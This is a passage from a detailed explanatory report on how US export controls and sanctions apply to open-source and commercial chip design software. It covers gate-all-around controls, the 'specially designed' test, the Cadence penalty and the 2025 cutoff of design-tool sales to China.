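If the maintainer improves the router and posts the changes for everyone, paragraph (c)(2) should not apply, even though the factory will benefit. The paragraph also appears not to cover helping the factory run the unmodified public version, because that software is published. This second reading is less certain, since such help may also involve unpublished technology.

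A private version that contains the foundry's confidential design rules may well not be subject to the EAR if the maintainer writes it in Munich from public code and Chinese data. It is also unpublished, so sending it to the factory for use there would require a licence under paragraph (c)(2). If the maintainer wrote the same version in California, it would be subject to the EAR as an item in the United States, and separate end-use controls could require a licence instead.

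Whether the control applies also depends on where the foundry uses the software. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) explains that a "facility" means a specific building, and that a site where only development happens is outside the control. BIS did not want to restrict offices that design ordinary smartphone chips for production elsewhere. Paragraph (c)(2) therefore does not normally cover helping a Chinese design company that has no factory, and most users of design software work at such companies.

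Whether paragraph (c)(2) applies also depends on the maintainer's employer. Individuals working for a company headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country are exempt, unless a company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country owns most of their employer. The exemption would cover the maintainer's work for a qualifying German firm but not freelance work for the foundry. It is less clear how the rule applies to an unpaid volunteer who helps the foundry directly, so a maintainer in that position would be wise to ask BIS.

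Passing the request to a German colleague is not safe either. BIS defines facilitating as making a transaction easier "by helping to bring about" the shipment. It allows administrative or clerical staff to refer requests to non-US persons if the staff are only carrying out someone else's decision, but a lead maintainer is unlikely to fit that description. BIS also warns that unpublished source code acquired in the United States remains controlled when someone later releases it to Chinese nationals.

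The protection for published software does not apply to paragraph (b), which covers weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence. Under that paragraph, "support" includes any service that a US person knows may assist the prohibited use or user. Knowingly installing the public router for a Chinese military-intelligence agency would need a licence. Posting the router on a website where the agency might find it is much harder to describe as support, because the developer has no particular user in mind.

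### Hosted tools

The American team could also let people use the router through a website. A user in Shenzhen uploads a netlist, the router runs on a server in Oregon, and the user downloads the finished layout.

According to ESD Alliance guidance, providing software as a service "does not inherently involve an export". The user runs the program without receiving a copy. This guidance matters most for unpublished tools, because anyone may already download the public router.

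If the website sends part of a private program to the user's computer, that part has left the country. Files that the service creates may also be controlled, according to ESD Alliance. On a plain reading, a layout stored on the Oregon server is in the United States, so it can be subject to the EAR when the user downloads it. The user could avoid that particular U.S. connection by running the public router in Shenzhen.

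Hosting does not exempt the team from the restrictions in section 744.6 if it knowingly services a factory's private version. It also does not avoid sanctions, because hosting is a service.

### Sanctions and the Linux maintainers

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most US economic sanctions. Its rules are separate from the EAR and can prohibit dealings with a person or company even when the item involved is not controlled. A project can therefore publish its code lawfully under the EAR and still risk violating sanctions by working with one of its contributors.

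In October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, removed about a dozen people with apparent Russian connections from the kernel's list of maintainers, citing "various compliance requirements". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision. Another kernel developer, James Bottomley, later summarised the legal advice, saying that people could not be listed as maintainers if their employer was under OFAC sanctions or belonged to a sanctioned company.

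The kernel stayed public. The removed maintainers could still download it, and their earlier work remained in it. The restriction concerned collaboration, and their removal did not mean that the source code had become subject to the EAR.

A chip design project needs to distinguish the Entity List from OFAC's blocking list. The Entity List restricts sending items that are subject to the EAR, and BIS notes that its controls do not restrict imports from China. Accepting a patch from an engineer at a listed Chinese company is therefore not an export, and a public reply normally counts as published. OFAC's blocking sanctions can prohibit both providing services to a company and receiving them from it. If a contributor's employer is on the blocking list, reviewing and merging its patches may be prohibited even if every message is public. It is unclear how much ordinary open-source collaboration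 counts as a prohibited service, so projects need advice on the particular sanctions programme.

### Eight activities of one project

The table applies these readings to the imaginary American team and its router. "Controlled" means that the rules apply, though the team may not always need a licence.

| Activity | Controlled? | Main rule | How sure is the reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor in Shanghai gets access to the private branch | Yes; usually no licence for an ordinary company, but one for a listed company | Section 734.13, Entity List | High |
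| A Chinese student in California reads a foundry's confidential design rules on the project's server | Yes; the licence requirement depends on the data's classification | Sections 734.13 and 734.15 | High |
| A developer answers a listed company's question in the public issue tracker | No | Section 734.7 | Fairly high; BIS has no known ruling on issue trackers |
| A developer coaches the same company's engineers in a private call | Yes, if the call includes unpublished technology | Section 734.15, Entity List | Moderate; general advice can be hard to separate from technology |
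| The project publishes source code that decrypts IEEE 1735 blocks with standard algorithms | No, and it need not notify BIS | Sections 734.7(b) and 742.15(b) | Fairly high |
| An American maintainer in Munich sends a private version to a Chinese advanced-node factory as a freelancer | Yes; needs a licence | Section 744.6(c)(2) | High if the factory uses it where it produces the chips |
| A user in Shenzhen runs the public router on the project's US server | Running it: no. Downloading the layout: possibly | Sections 734.3 and 734.13 | Moderate |
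| The project merges a patch from an engineer whose employer is under OFAC blocking sanctions | Not by the EAR; possibly by sanctions | OFAC regulations | Low; depends on the sanctions programme and the work |

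## What does the 2022 control on gate-all-around design software cover, and can an open tool meet it?

The control on design software for gate-all-around chips began in December 2021, when the 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to add this software to their common list, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine* (2022). The revised lists, which the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021) dates to 22 December, have no legal force of their own, so each state has to write the changes into its national rules.

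BIS did this in *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), a rule of 15 August 2022. Section 1758 is the part of a 2018 law that tells BIS to control emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The other three technologies were gallium oxide and diamond, which are materials for high-power and high-frequency chips, and a type of combustion for gas turbines. BIS implemented the controls on these four first and left the rest of the Wassenaar changes to *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).

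Most of the August rule took effect immediately, but the new entry for design software, 3D006, did not take effect until 14 October 2022. BIS's technical advisory committees had recommended letting industry comment on how the control would work, so BIS took comments until 14 September.

BIS gave mainly military and technical reasons for the control. Gate-all-around transistors are key to manufacturing at 3 nanometres and below, and chips that use them can be faster, more efficient and more resistant to radiation, which matters for defence and communications satellites. Neither the rule nor the press release mentions artificial intelligence. The US published its first broad controls on AI chips for China a week before 3D006 took effect, but they were a separate, unilateral measure.

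The EU adopted the same entry through Delegated Regulation 2023/66, according to WorldECR's *Updated EU control list includes ECAD technology and chem/bio software*. European exporters of design software are therefore subject to much the same wording as American ones.

### What the entry covers

A program has to meet three conditions to fall under 3D006:

1. It is ECAD software, which the entry defines as tools for designing, analysing, optimising and validating the performance of chips or circuit boards.
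2. It is specially designed for developing chips that contain any GAAFET structure.
3. It is also specially designed for one of two jobs: (a) taking a design from RTL to GDSII or an equivalent standard, or (b) optimising "power or timing rules".

The legal definition of GAAFET covers both nanosheets and nanowires. Under the EAR, "development" includes design and layout, so ordinary chip design counts as development.

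The third condition excludes some tools. Verilator does not produce layouts, so even a version written only for gate-all-around projects would probably not meet it. KLayout, a layout viewer, would also seem to fall outside the control even with gate-all-around checking rules, because checking a layout is different from producing or optimising one. BIS has not confirmed these readings of the text.

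It is less clear whether a program must cover the whole route from RTL to GDSII or whether a tool for one stage, such as a router, also qualifies. Read narrowly, paragraph (a) covers only a complete flow, and BIS describes such a flow in the rule, with design planning, power optimisation, synthesis, clock tree and routing. But BIS also notes that vendors often sell ECAD software in modules, which suggests that it did not expect a vendor to escape the control by selling the stages separately. Either way, a module that improves timing could meet paragraph (b) on its own. Writing the layout in a different file format would not avoid the control, since BIS later named OASIS, the main alternative to GDSII, as an example of an equivalent standard.

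Entry 3D006 covers the tool, not the process design kit (PDK). BIS wrote that a specially designed tool is controlled whether the exporter sends it with a PDK or separately. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose router should not become a 3D006 tool because a customer loads a gate-all-around PDK into it.

### Which exports need a licence?

BIS controls 3D006 software for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, under NS column 2 and AT column 1 of the Country Chart. China has an X in NS column 2, so an export there needs a licence, whereas 3D991 software can go to an ordinary Chinese customer without one. Germany and Japan have no X in that column, so an ordinary export to a customer in either country does not need a licence.

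Two licence exceptions matter most:

- Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) lets exporters send some controlled items to allied countries, with conditions such as a signed statement from the recipient. BIS mentioned it as a possible route for 3D006 software.
- Technology and Software under Restriction (TSR) lets exporters send software to a wider group of countries if the recipient promises in writing not to pass it on improperly. The entry marks TSR as not available. That mainly affects customers in places such as Taiwan and Israel, because TSR does not extend to China.

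The 2022 wording appears to be current. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) revised nine existing entries, but not 3D006. No later amendment is known.

### How the "specially designed" test works

Most of the difficulty with 3D006 comes from the term "specially designed", which appears in both of its main conditions. Section 772.1 of the EAR defines the term in two parts, with paragraph (a) catching items and paragraph (b) releasing some of them. An exporter can start with either part. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explains that one release under paragraph (b) is enough to take an item out of the definition.

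#### The catch

Under paragraph (a)(1), software is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the functions or performance that the entry describes. BIS illustrates this with a control-list entry for equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges by electrical means. The entry does not cover a garage door opener, even though somebody could use its signal to set off a charge, because its short range and simple encoding are not what a detonator needs. The entry would cover a transmitter built with a longer range and signals specific to blasting caps.

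A general-purpose router is somewhat like the garage door opener. Given a suitable PDK, the router can draw the wires of a gate-all-around chip, though its developers may have built nothing into it for that purpose. The comparison is imperfect because the opener would be a poor detonator, while the router might be very good at gate-all-around chips. BIS also warns that several products can share a property that meets the test, so a vendor can't escape paragraph (a)(1) just by pointing out that its tool also works on older transistors.

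Paragraph (a)(2) is wider and covers software "for use in or with" a commodity on the control list. It fits a program that runs inside a controlled machine, but it is debatable whether engineers use a design tool "with" the chip they are designing. For entries that control software by its function, as 3D006 does, BIS tells exporters to analyse (a)(1), so (a)(1) is probably the main test here.

#### The releases

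Four of the six releases are unlikely to help a design tool. Release (b)(1) requires an official determination. Release (b)(2) is for screws, washers and similar parts. Release (b)(5) covers general-purpose software written with no particular commodity or type of commodity in mind, and BIS might well consider an integrated circuit a type of commodity. Release (b)(6) is for entries with only anti-terrorism controls, and 3D006 is not one of them.

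The industry has concentrated on (b)(3) and (b)(4).

Release (b)(3) applies if the software has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent "form" and "fit", as software used in or with an item that has reached production and is either uncontrolled or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. For software, form means the design, logic flow and algorithms, and fit means the ability to connect with other items. The developer's original intention does not matter, so a tool written for a controlled purpose can leave the control once it is in use with ordinary products.

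BIS explains "equivalent" with the example of a fuel pump. If a manufacturer takes a pump from a lightly controlled aircraft and reshapes it only to fit a military aircraft, the pump is still equivalent. It is no longer equivalent if the manufacturer also uses stronger materials so that it can pump at higher pressure. By the same reasoning, a router that gains a reader for a new kit's file format has probably changed only in fit. If it gains a new algorithm for placing nanosheet cells, its form has changed, and (b)(3) would no longer cover the new version just because it covered the old one.

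Release (b)(4) applies if the developers made the software knowing it would be for use with both controlled items and items that have no control or only an anti-terrorism one. It does not matter which use came first or brings in more money. Even if this wider purpose is obvious, the exporter can use the release only with documents from the time of development that show it, such as design concepts, marketing plans or contracts.

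An open-source project could often produce these records more easily than a company, because its design discussions and dated code changes are usually public. But the records can also hurt the project, because if every message about a module mentions only nanosheets, nobody can later claim that its developers had older transistors in mind.

#### A problem with the releases

Read literally, (b)(3) and (b)(4) might release almost everything in 3D006. The definition treats entry 3A991, which covers many ordinary chips, as having only anti-terrorism controls. A gate-all-around phone processor can fall under 3A991, and such processors are in production. If design software counts as used "with" the chips engineers design on it, then even a tool that works only on nanosheets is used with a lightly controlled product in production, and (b)(3) would seem to release it.

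BIS is very unlikely to have intended the control to disappear once someone sells a phone with a gate-all-around chip. It could argue that a design tool is not used "in or with" the finished chip, but on that reading the releases might not apply to general-purpose tools either. The literal argument is weaker for a tool that only serves designers of powerful AI chips. According to the eCFR, entry 3A090, which covers those chips, is also subject to regional stability controls.

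### Is a tool for both kinds of transistor caught?

BIS recognised part of the problem when it wrote the control. It observed that ECAD tools differ by capability, not by type of chip, and that whether a tool meets the "specially designed" requirement "can be difficult to ascertain" because vendors keep details of their software confidential. BIS had not settled which software the entry would cover when it created it, and asked the public which features are particularly suited to gate-all-around circuits. The candidates it listed included placement and routing, clock-tree timing, power and heat, and signal integrity.

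Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* reports comments companies filed in September 2022. Synopsys asked BIS to confirm publicly that (b)(3) and (b)(4) can release design software from 3D006. In a joint filing, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens asked how "specially designed" applies to software that is common to gate-all-around chips and other chips, and to software that is not. They called this a "binary and threshold question" because a company needs the answer before it can classify its products.

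STMicroelectronics, a chipmaker based in Switzerland, wanted similar confirmation for some ECAD software. It also pointed out that the EU has no standard definition of "specially designed" and leaves the interpretation to each member state's agency. Italian and French authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same tool under the same entry, and neither would have to follow the American catch and release.

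An Ad Hoc Working Group on Item 3D6, which semiconductor companies had formed after the Wassenaar decision, also submitted comments. It estimated that the three leading vendors had 5,000 to 10,000 customers worldwide, many of which could need a licence "when and if" anyone identified software that met the test. This wording suggests that the group did not yet accept that any product met it. The group asked BIS to allow TSR, as did Synopsys and STMicroelectronics. It also urged officials to consider software piracy in the destination country when reviewing licence applications, because a pirated copy keeps its essential capabilities and its user may ignore the export rules.

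BIS is not known to have addressed tools that serve both kinds of transistor. Its general guidance on "specially designed" was last updated in December 2016, long before 3D006 existed.

A tool probably falls outside 3D006 if the same code serves both gate-all-around and older transistors. Otherwise the entry would cover nearly every digital design tool that works at the most advanced nodes, and the words "specially designed" would exclude very little. BIS also asked which features are "particularly suited" to GAAFET circuits, which suggests a narrower control. A vendor that adds an engine only for nanosheets has a weaker case for exclusion, at least for that engine. Anyone can ask BIS for a classification. Under a special procedure, BIS can rule that software should not count as specially designed even if it meets none of the other releases, but only if the Commerce, Defense and State departments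 all agree.

### A public router, a public nanosheet module and a private fork

Suppose an American university team publishes a general-purpose place-and-route program under the BSD licence. It works with any process design kit (PDK) that describes its cells and wiring rules in standard formats, and researchers have used it at several old nodes. An engineer in Shanghai wants to use it on a gate-all-around chip.

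Because the program is published, the engineer can download it without a licence, and nobody has to compare it with 3D006. The team does not have to keep documents for (b)(4) or decide whether its router is specially designed for GAAFETs. If the program were proprietary, the team would have a good argument that it was not specially designed for them, but BIS has not confirmed that argument.

Suppose the team publishes a second program, a module that works only on nanosheet chips. A designer who wants more current from a fin transistor has to add a whole fin, but can get it from a nanosheet transistor by making the sheets wider. The module finds signals that arrive too late and widens the sheets in the cells along their paths, while keeping other cells narrow to save power.

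This module fits 3D006 about as closely as any program could. It is ECAD software, its central function exists only because of gate-all-around transistors, and it optimises timing and power. But it is published, like the router, so the engineer in Shanghai can download it on the same terms. An open tool can therefore match the description in 3D006 without any legal effect.

A chip company in San Jose then copies the module into a private repository and improves it. If it wants to send the improved version to a design office in Shanghai, it has to work through the whole test:

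1. The improved version is subject to the EAR, because it is unpublished software in the United States.
2. It is ECAD software.
3. The function that widens the sheets gives the module a property peculiarly responsible for designing GAAFET chips. Paragraph (a)(1) therefore catches it under the second condition of 3D006.
4. The same function was built to improve timing, so (a)(1) also catches it under paragraph (b) of the entry.
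5. The company has no official determination for (b)(1), and its developers plainly had a particular type of chip in mind, which rules out (b)(5).
6. Its design notes mention only nanosheets, so they do not support (b)(4).
7. No tool for fin transistors has the same function, so the company can't rely on use with older chips for (b)(3).

The improved module probably belongs in 3D006, and the company needs a licence to send it to Shanghai. It could argue from the literal wording that its module is already in use with ordinary phone chips, but relying on this without asking BIS would be risky. An export to an ordinary customer in Germany would not need a licence. Showing the source code to a Chinese engineer in San Jose who is not a permanent resident would need one, because that is a deemed export to China.

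(b)(4) might release the timing engine if the company had planned from the start to write one engine for both fins and nanosheets, and had kept the plans. If the company instead added support for fins two years later, (b)(4) would not release the original version, but (b)(3) might release the new one once designers were using it for fin-based chips in production.

### Open kits for imaginary factories

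An open tool needs a process design kit (PDK) to produce a layout, and as far as is known, no foundry has released a gate-all-around PDK to the public on open terms. Universities have instead built predictive kits, which describe a plausible manufacturing process that no factory runs.

FreePDK3, from North Carolina State University, is the clearest example for gate-all-around chips because it models a 3-nanometre process with nanosheet transistors. Arizona State University's ASAP5 describes a predictive 5-nanometre process. PROBE3.0, a framework from UC San Diego, generates kits and cell libraries so that researchers can compare choices at a hypothetical 3-nanometre node. The size in a kit's name is not enough to identify which transistor it uses, since Samsung and TSMC switched to gate-all-around transistors at different nodes. That information is in the kit's transistor models.

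Predictive kits differ from a foundry's kit in several ways:

- Their authors take dimensions and electrical behaviour from research papers, industry roadmaps and simulation. A foundry fits its models to measurements of chips it has made, and updates them as the process improves.
- They have a simplified set of design rules. A foundry's rules at these nodes run into the thousands, and many exist because of problems that engineers found in the factory.
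- They come with a modest library of cells, if any. A customer of a real foundry can also get memories, input and output circuits and other tested blocks.
- Nobody can manufacture the result. If an engineer finishes a layout with FreePDK3 and wants a working chip, most of the physical design has to be done again with a foundry's kit.

Researchers can still use such a kit to test whether one placement method beats another when the cells are very small, or whether power wires on the back of a chip would leave more room for signals. But they can't use it to show that a design would meet its speed target at Samsung or TSMC.

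A predictive kit that anyone can download and share is published, as the tools are. But if a researcher had improved the kit with confidential measurements from a foundry, they would probably have no right to publish that version, and some of the data could fall under a newer control on gate-all-around technology.

### The 2024 control on gate-all-around technology

In September 2024 BIS added 3E905, an entry for technology to develop or produce chips with GAAFET structures. By then BIS was giving AI as a reason, and wrote that more efficient gate-all-around chips enable faster and more robust AI.

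BIS limited 3E905 to process technology for making GAAFET structures in a wafer production facility, although the entry's heading sounds as if it could cover chip design. This technology includes process recipes, which are the conditions and settings for a particular manufacturing step. A note to the entry expressly excludes chip designs (such as GDSII layout files), EDA tools, and other technology used to produce a layout. It also excludes the vertical gate-all-around structures in 3D NAND memory. The 2022 text of 3D006 has no such note on memory.

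The entry covers only "required" technology, which the EAR define as the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled characteristics. In BIS's example, an entry controls a product that runs at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer can reach only 399 with methods A, B and C, and must add D and E to reach 400, so only D and E are required. For a nanosheet chip, the method of removing the material between the sheets so that the gate can surround them would probably be required, but a cleaning step also used for fin transistors probably would not.

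#### What happens to a PDK?

BIS added a note that 3E905 and an older technology entry, 3E001, do not apply to PDKs unless they include libraries that implement functions or technologies for chips in 3A001. That entry covers certain high-performance and specialised chips. A foundry's ordinary gate-all-around PDK therefore falls outside 3E905, but that alone doesn't exempt it from the EAR. A confidential PDK in the United States can still fall under a less strict entry, and the limits on particular customers and uses still apply. The foundry's contract will usually be stricter than these rules.

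The 2024 rule added one entry that might concern open-source developers, 3D907, which covers software that reconstructs a chip's layout from electron-microscope images, mainly for reverse engineering. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the US chipmakers' trade group, asked BIS whether the entry covers software that recovers only part of a layout. The exclusion for published software applies to 3D907 as it does to 3D006.

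#### Foreign employees and the general licence

Exporting 3E905 technology to any country requires a licence, unless an exception or a general licence applies. BIS presumes that it will approve applications for exports to a group of allies and refuse those for China and other countries of concern. It decides the rest case by case. A new exception, Implemented Export Controls, removes the need for individual licences for exports to countries that have adopted equivalent controls.

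The requirement for deemed exports is narrower, covering only people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a country of concern. BIS worried that a strict rule would drive away skilled staff, so it issued a general licence, a standing permission for a class of transfers. The licence lets employers keep sharing 3E905 technology, including future versions, with people from these countries who were already employees or contractors on 6 September 2024 and are not on a prohibited list. Employers that use the licence must report to BIS each year.

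A second part of the general licence covers exports to partners in allied countries for development or production that had begun by the same date.

The industry association found several gaps in these terms. BIS had not defined "wafer production facility", so it was unclear whether a small research line counted. The rule's introduction suggested that some employees must already have had access to the technology, but the regulation itself mentioned only employment. Employers must also report when a covered employee leaves, and the association asked whether they must report when an employee becomes a permanent resident and no longer needs permission. BIS later corrected some inadvertent errors in the rule, including in the reporting section.

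The general licence covers only 3E905 technology, and the San Jose company's private nanosheet module is software under 3D006. The company would therefore need a separate authorisation to release the module's source code to a Chinese employee, even one who joined before September 2024.

#### Researchers who have not published yet

Berkeley Lab advises its researchers to check whether their work involves the new entries before they share technology with foreign colleagues. It lists both 3D006 and 3E905 under gate-all-around technology and adds that the controls do not apply to fundamental research results intended for publication.

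3E905 will matter little to most people who write open design tools, since BIS excluded EDA tools and layouts from it, but their unpublished code can still fall under 3D006. Researchers who make transistors are more likely to have 3E905 technology. Suppose a university group develops its own recipe for etching nanosheets, is free to publish it, and plans to do so. A Chinese student who joins in 2026 can work on the recipe before the paper appears, because the fundamental research exclusion covers it.

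If a foundry lends the group a confidential recipe for comparison, the exclusion does not cover the foundry's data. If that data meets 3E905, the new student would need a licence to see it, and the general licence would not apply because the student was not yet in the group in September 2024. The group could withhold the foundry's file from the student and continue to share its own results. It would also have to be careful with the draft paper, since a table comparing the two recipes could reveal the foundry's settings before anyone had agreed to publish them.

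## What other US restrictions on design software apply to China, and do they touch open tools?

Entry 3D006 covers only tools specially designed for gate-all-around chips. Most commercial design software has stayed in the less restrictive entry, 3D991, but BIS has also restricted it through the Entity List, a rule about what the customer will design, newer control-list entries and, for a few weeks in 2025, letters to the three main suppliers.

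### Listed customers

Huawei's 2019 listing restricts updates and renewals of American design tools as well as new sales. In 2020 BIS added a foreign direct product rule specifically for Huawei. The rule matters mostly for finished chips, but on a plain reading it can also cover a commercial design tool that a foreign company developed with certain US software or technology.

BIS's case against Cadence shows how the Entity List applies to design tools. Between September 2015 and September 2020, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied Central South CAD Center, an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. According to BIS's case document, the items fell under 3D991, 3E991 (the matching entry for technology), 3B991.b.2.c (special hardware for chip design) or EAR99. These classifications all carry light controls, and the subsidiary needed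 a licence because its customer was on the Entity List.

The Department of Justice pointed to a clue in Cadence's own customer database, which listed the centre at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. The university had an address at 54 Deya Road. Cadence admitted to 56 violations involving about $45.3 million of products, and in July 2025 BIS announced a $95 million penalty.

Cadence broke the rules by supplying a customer it had reason to know was the university. The Entity List does not cover published code, so the same knowledge would make no difference there. The maintainers of a public repository could notice bug reports from the university and still leave the code online without a licence.

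### Chips that a Chinese factory will make

Section 744.23 of the EAR, BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence for design software when the exporter knows that someone will use it to design an advanced-node chip for production in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A logic chip is advanced-node if it is made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or if it has fin or gate-all-around transistors. The rule also covers TCAD (technology computer-aided design) software, which simulates how a factory's process steps form a transistor and how that transistor behaves.

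If a Shanghai company that is not on the Entity List designs a 7-nanometre processor to be made at a Chinese foundry, Cadence needs a licence to supply the routing tool. This requirement does not apply if TSMC will make the processor in Taiwan, even if the chips later go to China for ordinary packaging. It would apply to designers in Singapore who planned to use the Chinese foundry, because it depends on the location of the factory, not the designers.

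Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes having reason to know, so a vendor that helps a customer set up the vendor's router for a Chinese foundry's FinFET PDK would find it hard to claim ignorance.

The restriction can also apply after a tool is sold. Section 744.23 covers transfers within a country, which the EAR define as a change in an item's end use or end user. Suppose the Shanghai company bought the router for television chips at an old node, then decided to use it on the 7-nanometre processor. On a plain reading, the company would need a licence for that change.

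No licence exception is available for this use, and BIS presumes that it will refuse applications for Chinese companies. However, it reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made item that does not need a licence under this section performs the same function. A vendor might therefore cite a Chinese company's routing software. OpenROAD may do some of the same work without needing a licence, but it would be harder to cite because it comes from California.

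The general prohibition and the paragraph on design software cover only items "subject to the EAR". Neither applies to the public version of OpenROAD, even if its developers know that a company is using it on a chip for a Chinese foundry.

This wording dates from February 2025, and ESD Alliance described the rule to its members in the same terms in June 2026. BIS amended part 744 again in November 2026, but its summary of that amendment mentions no change to the control on design software. The paragraph is probably unchanged, though an exporter should check the current text.

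### Packaging, multipatterning and masks

In December 2024 BIS created entries that describe some design software by its function. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers three kinds:

- 3D992.b covers software designed to combine several dies (separate pieces of silicon) into one chip package. The software must offer floor planning, which arranges the large blocks, and must be able to design or simulate the dies and the package together.
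- 3D993.b covers ECAD software designed or modified for chips that use multipatterning.
- 3D993.c covers computational lithography software for the masks used in deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines.

Packaging matters for AI because leading AI chips put processor dies next to stacks of fast memory. DUV machines cannot print very fine lines close together in a single exposure, so factories use multipatterning, which splits one layer of the chip across two or more masks and prints them in turn. BIS was concerned that this lets older machines make advanced-node chips.

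Design software has to prepare for the split across masks. Two wires that are too close together have to go on different masks. If three wires are too close to one another, two masks are not enough, and the router has to move one wire. Light blurs small shapes, so computational lithography software later distorts the shapes on the mask to make the printed ones come out right.

Exporters need a licence to send 3D992 software anywhere in China. For 3D993 software, whether they need one seems to depend on the customer and the use, because the requirement is in the same section of the EAR as the one for a group of factory machines. BIS said those machines had legitimate uses in less advanced production and did not warrant "nationwide license requirements".

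BIS used "designed" in 3D992.b and "designed or modified" in the two parts of 3D993, rather than "specially designed", so the releases that might free a general-purpose tool from 3D006 do not appear to help here. Read literally, 3D993.b could cover almost any modern router that handles multipatterning, even one that also works on old processes. But when BIS wanted to stop the main suppliers' sales to China five months later, it named 3D991, which suggests that much of their software was still classified under 3D991.

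The entries do not themselves say "subject to the EAR", but like 3D006 they do not affect published software. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong have already published OpenILT, an open computational lithography program. An unpublished American version could still fall under 3D993.c.

### Licence keys

The rule that licence keys share the classification of the software they unlock also dates from December 2024, and BIS specifically mentioned keys for design tools. Vendors commonly sell these tools on time-limited licences, so a newly listed customer may lose the use of installed software when its current key expires.

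An export licence for the software also covers its keys until the licence expires, but it does not cover upgrades. BIS did not change its policies on keys that turn on dormant features in a tool the customer already uses, and it asked the public whether it should address other ways of controlling access to software.

OpenROAD, Yosys, Verilator and KLayout don't need license keys. A copy that an engineer in Shenzhen downloaded in 2023 will keep working even if the US later restricts the engineer's employer.

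### The cutoff of May to July 2025

On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence for EDA software and technology classified under 3D991 and 3E991. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Multiple Companies Disclose Receiving BIS Orders to Halt China Exports* (2025), which quotes Cadence's filing, the requirement applied whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere in the world. Before then, Cadence had not needed a licence to supply this software to most Chinese customers.

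Siemens received its notice the same day. In *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025), the head of Siemens's software business named the same two ECCNs and said the company had restricted access to the software and technology they covered.

Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, a day after publishing its financial forecasts, and promptly suspended them. Synopsys (2025) mentioned only "new export restrictions related to China", without naming any ECCNs. Trivium China's *Synopsys halts China sales amid uncertainty over EDA export controls* (2025) reported that the company then stopped sales in China while the letter's scope was still unclear.

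BIS used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. Cadence had already received one in November 2021 about Central South CAD Center, under the rule on military end users. The 2025 letters were much wider. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* explains that BIS had traditionally used the letters for specific companies, but now treated China as a whole as an unacceptable risk. BIS had also used one in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's sales of its H20 AI chip.

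According to Kirkland & Ellis, Chinese customers could continue to use design software already installed on their own computers, but the suppliers could not provide updates, patches or other services. A company in the middle of a project could therefore keep working for a time, but it could not get a fix if its tool failed on a new design, and it might have trouble when its license keys expired.

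The official reason for the letters was the risk that the software would reach Chinese military users, but the trade dispute may have been another. Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* describes the restrictions as a response to China's curbs on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. Under the deal that followed, the United States agreed to allow sales of chip design software, aircraft engines and ethane if China sped up export permits for critical minerals.

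BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, just under six weeks after the first letters. That day, Synopsys announced that the restrictions had ended "effective immediately". In a filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*, Cadence said that it was restoring its customers' access and that BIS had rescinded the licence requirements in its 23 May letter.

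Cadence's filing suggests that BIS rescinded only the restrictions imposed by its own letter. The Entity List, section 744.23 and the stricter control-list entries remained in force. A Shanghai company designing television chips could therefore buy the tools again, but Huawei's suppliers still needed a licence.

### Why the letters could not reach a public repository

An "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it. Kirkland & Ellis makes this point about the three suppliers, and it also applies to open-source projects. No open project is known to have received one, so the OpenROAD developers did not have to act when Cadence cut off its customers.

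A letter to the University of California would probably not have changed this. BIS can use such letters to require a licence for items subject to the EAR, as section 744.23 expressly provides for the letters it authorises. The public OpenROAD code is not subject to the EAR, so the university could have left the repository open, though it might have had to stop sending unpublished modules to China.

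The restrictions would also have been hard to enforce on an open project. Cadence could stop issuing keys and close customer accounts, but an open project has no keys to withhold, and copies of its code already exist in China. Even if the developers had taken the repository down, engineers there could have kept using and sharing the code.

The cutoff could still affect someone who combined open tools with commercial ones. Suppose a Shenzhen company used OpenROAD for placement and routing and a Siemens program to check the layout against a foundry's rules. It could still get new versions of OpenROAD but not updates to the Siemens program, and the foundry might not accept the design without those updates.

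### What Chinese customers did

According to TrendForce, Synopsys said its Chinese customers remained cautious about multi-year commitments after the cutoff ended and were questioning whether projects would get funding and reach tapeout. China still accounted for 14.2 percent of Synopsys's sales in the quarter to July 2025, more than any other country except the United States.

Synopsys's sales of pre-designed circuit blocks fell 11.3 percent from the previous quarter, to $427.6 million. Both the cutoff and problems with a large foundry customer contributed to the drop. The company expected these sales to be muted in 2026.

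Caution about American suppliers could help Chinese ones, such as Empyrean, without leading anyone to open tools. Tom's Hardware reported a concern that Chinese companies might turn to local alternatives or use more suppliers, but did not mention open source. Huawei had already said in 2023 that it had worked with Chinese software companies to develop design tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above.

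Huawei also seems to have kept some access to foreign tools. Tom's Hardware cites Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, as saying that design software had been among the last foreign technologies available to companies like Huawei. This is surprising because Huawei had been on the Entity List for six years. Old installed copies might partly explain the access, but Fedasiuk does not say in the cited remark how Huawei got the tools.

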